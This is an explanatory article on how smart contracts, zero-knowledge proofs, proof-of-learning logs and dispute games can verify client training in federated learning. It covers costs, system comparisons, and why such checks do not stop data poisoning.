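# Smart-Contract Verification of Client Training in Federated Learning, and Why It Does Not Stop Data Poisoning

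## Federated learning, smart contracts and what can be checked about a client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends in only the resulting update. Nothing in this arrangement forces a client to train honestly, or at all, so several research groups have built systems in which the client must prove to a smart contract, a program that all nodes of a blockchain execute, that it ran the agreed procedure. The contract can check whether an update was computed correctly from a dataset but not whether the dataset is true, so a client that trains correctly on falsified records passes.

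### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name and gave a procedure, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, that later systems still use. A server holds the current model, which is a long list of numbers (parameters) written $w_t$ for round $t$. It picks some of the clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ local examples into small batches and, for each batch $b$, nudges the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch:

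$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error, $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After an agreed number of passes over its data the client returns the parameters it has reached, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average,

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^k,$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients in that round. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. Some systems have clients send only the change from $w_t$, which carries the same information.

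Clients take many training steps between reports because communication is the bottleneck. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every step. It also means that anyone checking a client has a long computation to verify.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and three clients, A, B and C, train it on 100, 300 and 600 examples. They return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Weighted by the number of examples, the new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. But A reports its own number of examples. If it claims 9,100 instead of 100, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91 and the average drops to about 0.22. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) lists lying about the quantity and quality of local data among the basic kinds of client misbehaviour.

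### Why the server cannot look at the data

The server cannot settle this by inspecting A's records, because federated learning is designed to keep those records away from the server. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a data-protection briefing, describes how this limits checks on data quality. A developer who has all the data in one place can assess each source, compare sources, drop the poor ones and test the combined set for consistency. In federated learning, nobody can compare sources or examine the combined set, and it is hard to judge whether a given source is credible.

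Many deployments also hide the individual updates from the server. Under secure aggregation, each client adds a mask to its update, and the masks cancel in the sum, so the server can compute only the total.

Even a server that sees every update has trouble telling malicious updates from honest ones, because honest clients' data also differ. For example, one person types in dialect, and one hospital treats mostly children. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that a rule that discards updates far from the median may exclude honest users whose data are unusual.

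### What a dishonest client can do

Data poisoning means altering or inventing training data to change what the model learns. For example, a hospital could relabel a hundred tumour scans as healthy and then train on them exactly as agreed.

In model poisoning, the client crafts its update directly and need not train at all. Suppose client A, which has a tenth of the weight, wants the average to be zero. B and C together contribute 0.42 to the average, so A sends −4.2. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between data and model poisoning in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, and note that modern attacks compute the crafted update to evade common defences. Such an attacker would send a less conspicuous value than −4.2.

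A backdoor is behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while the model otherwise works normally. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except stop signs with a small yellow sticker, which it classifies as speed limits. Either kind of poisoning can create this backdoor. The attacker could train on mislabelled photographs of stickered signs or design the update directly.

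Free-riding is submitting an update without training, in order to get the finished model or the payment for helping to build it. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (2019), the first paper on the subject, gives lack of data and privacy concerns as motives. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) describes the simplest method, which is to send the received model straight back. Simple countermeasures at the server catch that, so the paper also studies free-riders who disguise the returned model with random changes. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes another method, in which the client subtracts one past global model from another and reports the difference as its own work. If the shared parameter moved from 0.40 to 0.44 last round, the free-rider reports a change of +0.04 this round, which looks much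 like the other clients' updates.

### Smart contracts and gas

A blockchain is an append-only record shared by many computers, called nodes, which agree on each addition through a fixed procedure, without a central authority. A smart contract is a program stored in that record. Every node runs it on the same inputs, so no single party can alter the result, and the code typically cannot change after deployment. Clients who distrust the server or one another can therefore rely on the contract's output without trusting whoever set it up.

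However, a contract can use only the data somebody sends it, so it cannot read a hospital's disk. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues note in *SoK*, a 2026 survey of verifiable federated learning, that contracts commonly get information from outside the chain through intermediaries called oracles.

On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain with smart contracts, every instruction has a listed price in a unit called gas, and whoever calls a contract pays for each instruction it executes. *ML Study of Malicious Transactions in Ethereum* (2024) explains that this rewards efficient code and prevents endless loops, because the caller's budget runs out. Ethereum also caps the gas in each block of transactions. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *protocol priorities update 2026* (2026), the cap rose from 30 million to 60 million, the first significant increase since 2021. *Building on Ethereum in 2026*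 predicts that the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will make a cap of roughly 200 million safe. The upgrade is still some way from the main network, since Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reports a date only for a test network.

### Why the training stays off the blockchain

A contract could ensure that a client trains correctly by doing the training itself, but gas prices make this impractical. Uploading MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, would have cost about 275 ether (Ethereum's currency) at 2019 prices, according to *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (2019). *Generation of Optimized Solidity Code for Machine Learning Models using LLMs* (2025) puts the cost of uploading just the parameters of a small digit classifier at 0.2949 ether, about $737. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference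 for DeFi Attack Mitigation* (2025) cites an earlier design that took 73,721,648 gas to deploy, which exceeds even the present limit for a whole block. That design was also less accurate on the chain, at 81%, than in ordinary software, at 86%. Contract languages have no native support for the fractional (floating-point) numbers that machine learning uses.

These figures cover only putting data or a finished model on the chain, and training would add to them. In one small demonstration, McMahan and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 199,210 parameters for 240 steps on 600 images, which required about 48 million adjustments of individual parameters. At two units of gas per adjustment, well below any realistic figure, those adjustments alone would need about 96 million gas, not counting the gas for computing the gradients.

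Training on the chain would also expose the records that federated learning is meant to keep with each client, because the nodes that execute a contract can read its inputs. On a public chain, everyone else can read them too. A private blockchain, open only to approved members, can avoid most of the fees, but its nodes could still read the records.

The client trains on its own machine, and the contract checks evidence about the result. *Advancing Blockchain-based Federated Learning through Verifiable Off-chain Computations* (2022) implements such a system for a health-care scenario and reports that the approach is feasible in specific deployments. This evidence usually relies on two cryptographic tools.

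### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. It works like a sealed envelope: the client publishes it now and can open it later, or prove things about the contents without opening it. Lesaignoux and colleagues use a standard form, the Pedersen commitment. To commit to a number $m$, the client picks a random number $o$ and publishes

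$$c = m \cdot G + o \cdot H,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, such as points on an elliptic curve. The commitment is hiding: because $o$ is random, $c$ could belong to any $m$. It is also binding. To open $c$ as some other number $m'$, the client would need an $o'$ with $m' \cdot G + o' \cdot H = c$, and finding one amounts to working out which multiple of $G$ gives $H$. The scheme assumes that nobody can do this. Binding concerns change and has no bearing on truth, so a client can commit to a false diagnosis as easily as to a correct one.

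A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that it knows a secret which satisfies some public condition, while revealing nothing else about the secret. Cryptographers call the secret the witness. In a proof of training, the witness includes the training data. Three properties define such a proof:

- Completeness: a prover who has a valid witness convinces an honest verifier.
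- Soundness: a prover who has no valid witness fails to convince the verifier, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement holds, and nothing more.

Suppose a client has published commitments to three numbers. It can prove that the third number is the product of the other two without revealing any of them to the verifier. Training consists largely of multiplications and additions, so a long enough chain of such statements can in principle cover a whole training run. A non-interactive proof is a single message, which the client can attach to a transaction. With the right kind of proof, checking that message takes far less work than repeating the computation, which makes verification feasible in a smart contract, where every instruction incurs a fee.

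### Four claims about a client

Rizzini and colleagues sort what a client could be asked to prove into four claims. Each claim refers to a public record of the round, which consists of the starting model, the declared training procedure, a round identifier, and a handle for the client's dataset (a short public stand-in, such as a commitment). They examined 13 systems, some built on zero-knowledge proofs and some on protected hardware, and counted how many include each claim. They also rated how easy each claim would be to implement, using their own qualitative judgement.

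| Claim | What the evidence establishes | Work grows with | Ease (of 5) | Systems (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The submission belongs to a dataset that matches a handle published earlier | Dataset size | 4 | 2 |
| Local training correctness | The update follows from the starting model by the declared procedure, on data that matches the handle | Passes × dataset size × model size | 1 | 6 |
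| Update admissibility | The update meets declared limits, for example on its size | Model size | 3 | 5 |
| Uniqueness | The evidence belongs to this round and no other | Constant | 5 | 1 |

Checking that a client ran its local training correctly is process verification, and testing whether its update is admissible is an update check. Verifying a more demanding claim does not, in general, verify the easier ones.

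If a hospital publishes a commitment to 10,000 scans, the commitment fixes the data, but the model updates that the hospital later submits could still be random numbers. If the hospital instead proves that it trained correctly, but doesn't have to use a dataset registered beforehand, it can invent a new dataset every round, train on it, and produce a valid proof each time.

Admissibility requires less than either. A typical update check limits the size of the change from the starting model. The free-rider who returns the model untouched submits a change of zero, which is within any limit. Rizzini and colleagues make the general point that a client can always pick numbers that satisfy the limits without doing any training, and an admissible update carries no information about where its data came from. Correct training also does not guarantee admissibility, because an honest run on unusual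 data can produce a change above the limit. If the declared procedure itself trims updates to fit the limit, a proof of training also proves that the update is within it.

Together, data binding and training correctness establish that the declared procedure produced this update from the registered dataset. This is the strongest claim a client can prove about its own training, although the registered records may still be false. Uniqueness can accompany any of the other claims, since it concerns which round the evidence belongs to. Without it, a client could train once and submit the same valid proof in every later round.

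Rizzini and colleagues also list the attacks that the claims help against, and data poisoning is not among them. They list training correctness and admissibility as defences against model poisoning and free-riding, though the change of zero suggests that training correctness does most to stop free-riders. Data binding counters the use of data outside the declared policy, and uniqueness counters replayed submissions.

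The easier a claim is to implement, the fewer systems tend to provide it. Local training correctness is the hardest claim to implement but the most common, while only one system provides uniqueness, which adds almost no overhead. The count of two systems for data binding is slightly uncertain, because elsewhere in the survey Rizzini and colleagues credit three with verifiable data usage. Either count is small for a claim that needs little more than a one-time commitment. Only one system, VerifiableFL, appears in their overhead figures under all four claims, and it relies on a kind of protected hardware that nobody yet sells.

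## Proving a training step to a smart contract

Before a contract can check that a client trained correctly, somebody has to turn "I ran the agreed procedure" into a mathematical statement. Let $\theta$ be the model that the client received, $\theta'$ the model that it sends back, and $h$ a commitment to its dataset. All three are public. The client proves that it knows a dataset $D$ and randomness $r$ such that

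$$\mathrm{Com}(D) = h \quad \text{and} \quad \theta' = \mathrm{Train}(\theta, D; r).$$

Train is the declared procedure with every detail fixed, including the step size and the number of passes over the data. The client keeps $D$ and $r$, which form the witness.

The randomness $r$ covers choices such as the order of the batches or the noise that some systems add to an update for privacy. A client that can pick $r$ freely can try many values and keep the one it likes best. *Fairness, Integrity, and Privacy in a Scalable Blockchain-based Federated Learning System* (Rückel, Sedlmeir and Hofmann, 2021) removes that freedom by computing the noise from a block's hash and the client's committed data. The client cannot predict the block when it commits to its data, and the other clients cannot recompute the noise because they do not know the data.

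In the same system, $h$ is a Merkle root. The client hashes its records in small groups, then repeatedly hashes the results together until a single value remains. Changing any record changes that value. Each client registers its root with the contract when it joins, and the later proof recomputes the root from the private records.

Most systems leave out $h$, so the client proves only that some dataset exists from which Train produces $\theta'$. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) aims to verify exactly this, that all local parameters come from "some local data". Leaving out $h$ also reduces the computation needed for the proof. In Rückel and colleagues' system, recomputing the Merkle tree took up more of the proof than any other operation.

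### One step as a list of equations

The kind of proof system these projects use works on a list of equations rather than ordinary program code. Each equation contains at most one multiplication of two variables, and the client proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations.

Take a model with two parameters, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, which predicts $w \cdot x$ for an example $x$ whose true value is $y$. The error measure is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$ and the step size is 0.1. The client receives $w = (1, 0)$ and holds one example, $x = (1, 2)$ with $y = 3$. The model predicts 1, which is 2 too low. The gradient is

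$$(w \cdot x - y)\,x = -2 \cdot (1, 2) = (-2, -4),$$

so the new parameters are

$$w' = (1, 0) - 0.1 \cdot (-2, -4) = (1.2,\ 0.4).$$

The updated model predicts 2 for the same example, and the error measure falls from 2 to 0.5. As a list of equations, the step looks like this:

| Equation | With the client's numbers |
|---|---|
| $p_1 = w_1 \cdot x_1$ | $1 = 1 \cdot 1$ |
| $p_2 = w_2 \cdot x_2$ | $0 = 0 \cdot 2$ |
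| $e = p_1 + p_2 - y$ | $-2 = 1 + 0 - 3$ |
| $g_1 = e \cdot x_1$ | $-2 = -2 \cdot 1$ |
| $g_2 = e \cdot x_2$ | $-4 = -2 \cdot 2$ |
| $10\,w'_1 = 10\,w_1 - g_1$ | $12 = 10 + 2$ |
| $10\,w'_2 = 10\,w_2 - g_2$ | $4 = 0 + 4$ |

The factor of 10 in the last two lines keeps all the values whole numbers. The contract receives $w$ and $w'$, while $x$, $y$ and the intermediate values $p_1$, $p_2$, $e$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ remain private.

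For this example, only $w' = (1.2, 0.4)$ satisfies the list. If the client submitted $(5, 5)$ instead, the sixth line would become the false statement $50 = 12$. However, $x = (2, 4)$ and $y = 3$ also give the gradient $(-2, -4)$ and therefore the same update, so the equations do not reveal which example the client used. A commitment adds equations that recompute $h$ from $x$ and $y$. If the client registered the first example, it can no longer use the second.

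### From training code to an accepted update

*Advancing Blockchain-based Federated Learning through Verifiable Off-chain Computations*, by Heiss, Grünewald and colleagues, shows how such a proof reaches a contract. Its health-care system is intended to let households with smartwatches jointly train a model that predicts the wearer's state of health.

A developer does the setup once. They write the training step in the language of ZoKrates, a toolkit for proofs on Ethereum, and ZoKrates compiles it into a list of equations. The developer then uses the equations to generate a proving key for the clients and a verification key, which becomes part of a contract that ZoKrates writes.

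The keys belong to a proof system called Groth16, which turns all the equations into a single identity between polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so testing the identity at one random point is almost as good as checking every equation. Key generation picks this point and hides it inside the keys. Anyone who knows the point can forge proofs, so the clients have to trust the developer to forget it. *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* (Lee, Heiss and colleagues, 2024), which extends the prototype to data signed by sensors, recommends that several parties generate the keys together, so that a forger would need the secrets of all of them. Rückel and colleagues note that the clients' data would stay private even if someone could forge proofs.

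After that, training proceeds in cycles:

1. The client reads the current model from the contract and takes one batch of records from its data source.
2. It evaluates the equations on these inputs. The result is the witness, which contains a value for every variable in the list, and it includes the new parameters.
3. It computes the proof from the witness and the proving key, and sends the proof and the new parameters to the blockchain in one transaction.
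4. The verifier contract checks the proof.
5. A second contract, which manages the model, makes sure that this account has not yet contributed in the current cycle and works the new parameters into a running average.
6. When a fixed time has passed, the average becomes the new shared model, whether or not every client has submitted.

The list of participating accounts is fixed in advance. Every batch has the same size and the contract takes a plain average, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating how much data it has, as it could under Federated Averaging. But each cycle covers only one batch, so the system loses the communication savings of Federated Averaging.

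The transaction itself has two other weaknesses. A client can replay an update that the contract has already accepted, which Lee and colleagues would prevent with a batch counter signed by the sensor. The new parameters are also stored on the chain in plain form, where anyone with access can study them for traces of the training data. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that false records corrupt the model even when the proof is valid.

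### Whole numbers, fixed sizes and a linear model

ZoKrates offered only unsigned integers, but training needs fractions and negative numbers. Heiss and colleagues therefore multiply the fractions by a scaling factor and store each number's sign as a separate Boolean value. They also had to rewrite addition, subtraction and multiplication so that each operation works out the sign of its result and stays within the permitted range.

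Scaling adds work to the proof. If 1.2 becomes 12 and 0.4 becomes 4, their product is 48, which stands for 0.48 at a scale of 100 instead of 10. To keep the numbers from becoming very large after a few multiplications, the program has to divide them back down, and the proof has to cover the division and the rounding.

The size of every input must also be fixed when ZoKrates compiles the program. The batch size is therefore part of the equations, and a client with 37 records cannot use keys made for 40. The same restriction made it hard to use exponential functions, which often help neural networks learn nonlinear relationships, so the prototype omits them. The paper describes it as a neural network with one hidden layer, but it can learn only linear relationships. It has nine inputs, six output classes and 60 parameters.

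### What the proofs cost

Heiss and colleagues tested the prototype on data from sensors worn by eight people during everyday and sports activities, with one person per simulated household. They ran everything on one 16-core desktop computer. Lee and colleagues later measured the same prototype as a baseline for their own system, counting its equations and the gas it used.

| Records per batch | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
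|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key generation, once (seconds; Heiss and colleagues) | 651 | 1,290 | 2,108 | 2,712 |
| Witness, every cycle (seconds; Heiss and colleagues) | 9 | 19 | 27 | 38 |
| Proof, every cycle (seconds; Heiss and colleagues) | 40 | 78 | 146 | 168 |
| Memory for the proof (GB; Heiss and colleagues) | 4.4 | 8.7 | 13.4 | 17.5 |
| Equations (millions; Lee and colleagues) | 2.24 | 4.52 | 6.80 | 9.08 |
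| Gas per update (millions; Lee and colleagues) | 2.32 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.31 |

With eight clients and batches of 40, the model reached an accuracy of 0.79 within 300 cycles. Each client needs 38 seconds per cycle for the witness and 168 for the proof, which would total about 17 hours over 300 cycles, for a model that an ordinary computer could train in moments.

Each additional record adds 228,156 equations. A model with 60 parameters would need only a little over 100 multiplications per record if its training step were written out like the two-parameter example above. Most of the difference probably comes from the workarounds. For example, the sign rules constantly require checking which of two numbers is larger, and a proof of this type has to do that by breaking the numbers into binary digits, with an equation for each digit.

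The timings depend heavily on software and hardware. When Lee and colleagues ran the baseline, key generation took only 44 to 170 seconds, and generating the proof took 28 to 114 seconds. The files were still large for such a small model, with a proving key of up to 4 GB. The proof was about 14 KB at every batch size.

Gas hardly changes with the batch size either, because it depends on the number of public values, which is the same whether the client trained on 10 records or 40. At the current limit of 60 million gas, an Ethereum block can hold about 26 such updates. Eight clients over 300 cycles would use about 5.5 billion gas, enough to fill 92 blocks.

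The original paper lists the cost of verification as 0.0024 to 0.0025 gas, which cannot be right because gas comes in whole units. These figures may be fees in ether. At a billionth of an ether per unit of gas, the 2.3 million gas that Lee and colleagues measured would cost 0.0023 ether.

### Models that are easier to prove

Some kinds of model do not need gradient steps at all. Linear regression has an exact solution,

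$$w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs and $Y$ the values to predict. Rückel and colleagues first tried to have the proof compute the inverse matrix $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, but the intermediate numbers could outgrow the proof system even for matrices of five rows and five columns. They then let the client compute an approximate inverse $Z$ with ordinary software and supply it as part of the witness. The proof only has to check that $(X^\top X)\,Z$ is close enough to the identity matrix. In the same way, someone who claims that the inverse of 4 is 0.25 can be checked with one multiplication and no division.

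For 1,000 records with four input features, the list has 798,659 equations, and the proof takes about 75 seconds on a rented server with 16 virtual processor cores. Both figures include recomputing the Merkle root. The smartwatch prototype needs more than eleven times as many equations for only 40 records, and it has no commitment. The two projects used different tools and solve different problems, but the comparison suggests that the form of the training algorithm affects the number of equations more than the amount of data does. The operations connected with this proof used about 2.2 million gas, or about $900 at late-2021 prices, and this did not grow with the dataset.

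Keshavarzkalhori, Pérez-Solà and colleagues (2023), in *Federify*, chose another model with simple training, Gaussian naive Bayes. It assumes that within each class every feature follows a bell curve, and it assigns a new case to the class whose curves fit best. Training consists of computing a mean and a variance for each feature in each class. Suppose a client has four healthy patients with resting pulses of 60, 70, 80 and 70. The mean is 70 and the variance is 50, and the proof has to establish that

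$$4 \cdot 70 = 60 + 70 + 80 + 70 \quad \text{and} \quad 4 \cdot 50 = 10^2 + 0^2 + 10^2 + 0^2.$$

The result does not depend on an earlier model, so $\theta$ drops out of the relation. *Federify* has no $h$ either.

Unlike the smartwatch clients, the clients in *Federify* encrypt their parameters before submitting them, and the proof also covers the encryption. The contract can add the encrypted values without decrypting them. The organisations that commissioned the model each hold a share of the decryption key. Enough of them must cooperate to reveal the sum, so no single organisation can read an individual client's means and variances.

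Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues also used ZoKrates and met the same restrictions. They add a constant to all the data to remove negative numbers, multiply by a power of ten to keep some decimal places, and fix the batch size in advance. With 15 features and 500 records, the client must store 6.62 GB of files for proving. A computer with 16 GB of memory could handle up to 1,000 records with 15 features, but 1,500 records required a larger machine. Gas use again depends on the number of features, not the number of records. Rizzini and colleagues put the verification of a client's training at more than 0.9 million gas.

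### Splitting a training run into linked proofs

Neither shortcut helps with models that learn through many gradient steps. A single proof for the whole run quickly becomes too large. Xing and colleagues estimate that for their small network that classifies irises into three species, generating the keys alone would take at least 30 terabytes of memory and nearly 1,000 days.

Their scheme, ZKP-FL (listed as zkPPFL by Rizzini and colleagues), cuts the run into identical pieces, so one list of equations and one pair of keys work for all of them. Each piece covers one flower in one round, so training the iris network on 75 flowers for 1,200 rounds takes 90,000 proofs. Generating the keys takes about 16 minutes on a machine with 4 GB of memory.

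The client also has to show that the model coming out of one piece is the model going into the next. Publishing the intermediate models would make this easy to check but could reveal the training data, so the client adds a random mask to each parameter. If a piece ends with a parameter of 1.2 and the mask is 7.3, the verifier sees 8.5 as both the output of that piece and the input of the next. A short extra proof shows, without revealing the mask, that the client used the same one both times, so the hidden parameter must also be the same. The client also adjusts the verification key so that the ordinary check still works on masked values.

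Unlike the smartwatch prototype, the iris network has a curved activation function, the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. It contains an exponential, which Xing and colleagues replace with the first terms of its Taylor series:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + \left(1 - x + \frac{x^2}{2!} - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^4}{4!} - \frac{x^5}{5!}\right)}$$

They choose the number of terms so that the error stays below 0.0001 on the values that come up in training. The approximation fails farther from zero. At $x = 5$ it gives −0.09, while the sigmoid is 0.993. This did no harm on the iris data, where the network reached 96% accuracy with or without the conversion. But a client with unusual data could run the declared procedure correctly and still get a useless result, because the procedure in the proof uses the approximation.

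Each of the 90,000 proofs takes 90 seconds to produce and 26 seconds to check. Done one after another, they would take the client more than 90 days to produce and the verifier more than 25 days to check. The proofs can run in parallel once training is finished, and the abstract's total of about a minute is based on this. That total fits the paper's other example, a house-price model with 500 proofs of 50 seconds each, but the iris network would need a minute and a half even with 90,000 processors.

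Larger pieces would mean fewer proofs to check. In the house-price example, combining ten rounds in each proof would reduce the total checking time from about 780 seconds to 57, but key generation would take ten times as long.

In this scheme the training organiser checks the proofs, and the smart contract only adds up the results. Moving the checks onto a public chain would be expensive. Lee and colleagues measured 559,376 gas for verifying a much simpler proof, used in registering a device. At that rate, a single client's 90,000 proofs would use about 50 billion gas, enough to fill more than 800 Ethereum blocks.

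### Recursive proofs and deep networks

A recursive proof removes the need to check each step separately. The proof for step 2 establishes that step 2 is correct and that the proof for step 1 was valid. The proof for step 3 does the same for step 2, and so on. Checking the last proof therefore verifies the whole run, so the work of verification no longer grows with the number of steps. However, the client has to prove that it checked the previous proof, as well as proving the training itself.

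Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, uses this approach for deep networks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, credits it with improving how proofs combine over many training steps, which is necessary for any use beyond toy examples. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Kaizen takes 882 seconds, almost 15 minutes, to prove one step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Rizzini and colleagues give a range of 6 to 22 minutes per step for medium-sized networks of this type. They say current systems can handle about 10 million parameters, with verification in under a second. At 882 seconds per step, proving 240 steps, the length of McMahan and colleagues' small digit-recognition demonstration, would take 59 hours.

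Other systems report very different times, partly because they prove different things:

| System | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 600 s, after 3,690 s for the commitment |
| VeriML | Small image network for handwritten digits | 16.7 s for a batch of 128 |
| zkDL (2023) | 8 layers, 10 million parameters | Under 1 s for a batch of 64, on a graphics processor |
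| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 | 882 s per step |
| DPproof (2024) | Classifier on prepared image features, with privacy noise | 100 hours |

The figures for VeriML and zkDL come from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the others from *zkLLMPoT*.

*zkDL* (2023) gets much of its speed from proving many layers and training steps in parallel. Training itself has to run in order, because each layer and step needs the result of the one before, but once the run is over, the client has all the intermediate values it needs for the proofs. The system also has a special method for ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and that ordinary proof equations handle badly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports a longer time for a network of this size, tens of seconds for the complete forward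 and backward computation.

Even so, zkDL seems far faster than Kaizen at a similar number of parameters. Part of the gap comes from the networks, because VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in an image. A single step therefore involves many more multiplications than one would expect from its parameter count. Recursion also adds work, and Rizzini and colleagues note that few recursive methods run well on graphics processors.

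Several of these proofs would not suit a smart contract. DPproof requires the verifier to stay online and exchange messages with the prover throughout. The logistic-regression proof in the table is 350 MB, about 25,000 times the size of the smartwatch proof. Checking a VeriML proof takes 1.2 seconds, hardly less than the 1.5 seconds needed to redo the training step. With zkDL, the verifier's work grows with the square root of the amount of committed data, which is modest for a computer but still costs gas.

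Rizzini and colleagues think verification costs could be reduced somewhat. A separate blockchain that specialises in checking proofs could verify them and post only a short confirmation to Ethereum, or one recursive proof could replace a batch of others.

For language models, the most promising approach so far is to prove less training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only two narrow matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents the first zero-knowledge proofs that cover this kind of fine-tuning end to end, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter updates. LoRA reduces the proving work by less than the number of trained parameters suggests, because both passes still run through the frozen model. Rizzini and colleagues also cite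 a 2025 system by Akgul and colleagues that proves fine-tuning at the scale of large language models. The same proof ties the run to a committed list of training data and to a round identifier, with little extra overhead.

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, certifies the outcome of training, whereas Kaizen has to prove every step. It produces a proof for a much larger model in less time than earlier systems took to prove one training step of a small one.

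These advances have yet to reach federated learning on a blockchain. Among the systems that Rizzini and colleagues surveyed, those with full zero-knowledge proofs of training handle only very small models. The more recent VerifBFL uses recursive proofs to show that a model reaches a certain accuracy, but they don't show that the client trained it as agreed. Every client also has to produce its own proof in every round. A hospital with a server room might manage this for a medium-sized neural network, but a phone could not.

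## Re-running the training, challenging it, or running it in protected hardware

A client that lacks the computing power for a zero-knowledge proof can keep a log of its training, and someone else can check the log by repeating parts of the run. Repeating a step takes about as much computation as the step itself. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at the AI company Gensyn, reports that proving the step cryptographically takes at least 10,000 times as much. A smart contract cannot repeat the steps, for the same reasons that keep training off the blockchain, so it has to act on what someone else reports.

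### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a log, designed to settle who trained a disputed model and to check hired workers who train on batches sent by the model's owner. The worker saves the parameters every $k$ training steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the step size. It encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it, and can publish it in a public ledger to establish its date. A smart contract could serve as that ledger.

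The verifier first checks where the run began, which is easy in federated learning because every client starts from the shared model. For each pass over the data, it then measures how far the parameters moved between consecutive checkpoints, picks the $Q$ largest moves, and repeats the $k$ steps behind each of them. If the log gives the parameters $W_{t+k}$ and the verifier arrives at $W'_{t+k}$, it accepts when the distance between them is small enough:

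$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because the same training code gives slightly different numbers on different hardware. The right value depends on the model, the data and the machines, and Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few training updates as a rule of thumb. They focus on the largest changes between checkpoints because honest training usually proceeds in small steps, while someone who invents checkpoints is likely to need a large jump somewhere.

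Later work found several ways around these checks. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces all the parameters to one number, so many different checkpoints can lie within the tolerance. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the correct result was (1.2, 0.4). With a tolerance of 0.05, (1.24, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.36) would also pass.

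*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes forged logs in which the updates are close to zero. When the verifier repeats such a step, the model hardly changes, whatever the data, so the result is close to the forged checkpoint. A tighter tolerance catches these forgeries, and it did not reject honest training in five test runs with a step size 100 times smaller than usual.

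A client can also forge the data entries in the log. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses replacing the recorded examples with others that produce almost the same update. In the two-parameter model, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), each with the value 3, gave exactly the same result. A log that passes therefore does not prove which records the client used. Arun and colleagues think methods of this kind may be suitable only for low-value tasks.

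### How a dispute works

A contract that acts on a verifier's report depends on the verifier to report correctly. A dispute game reduces that dependence. The contract accepts a result unless someone objects, and it settles an objection with one small calculation. Canetti and colleagues proposed a version for ordinary programs in 2013, and blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism use the idea to process transactions outside Ethereum's main chain.

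Verde adapts it to machine learning. The paper works out how to find and resolve the disagreement, but leaves payments and a referee that runs on Ethereum to future work. The deposits and penalties below therefore follow the usual blockchain design. Take a training run of 8,000 steps:

1. **Deposit.** The trainer locks money in the contract, which keeps it until the period for objections is over.
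2. **Claim.** The trainer submits a hash of its final result. During training it saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps.
3. **Challenge.** Someone else has run the same program and reached a different result. The challenger locks a deposit and submits its own hash.
4. **Finding the step.** Each side sends the hashes of its 20 checkpoints. If they agree on the seventh and differ on the eighth, the runs parted between steps 2,800 and 3,200. Both sides repeat those 400 steps, this time saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and compare again. Repeating one stretch of 20 steps then identifies the step.
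5. **Finding the operation.** A training step consists of many operations in a fixed order, such as matrix multiplications. Both sides hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the contract looks for the first one on which they differ.
6. **Ruling.** If the sides disagree about which operation belongs there, the contract consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, it traces the value back to the previous checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which they agreed. If they disagree only about the output, the contract performs the operation itself.
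7. **Penalty.** The contract takes the loser's deposit and passes part of it to the winner.

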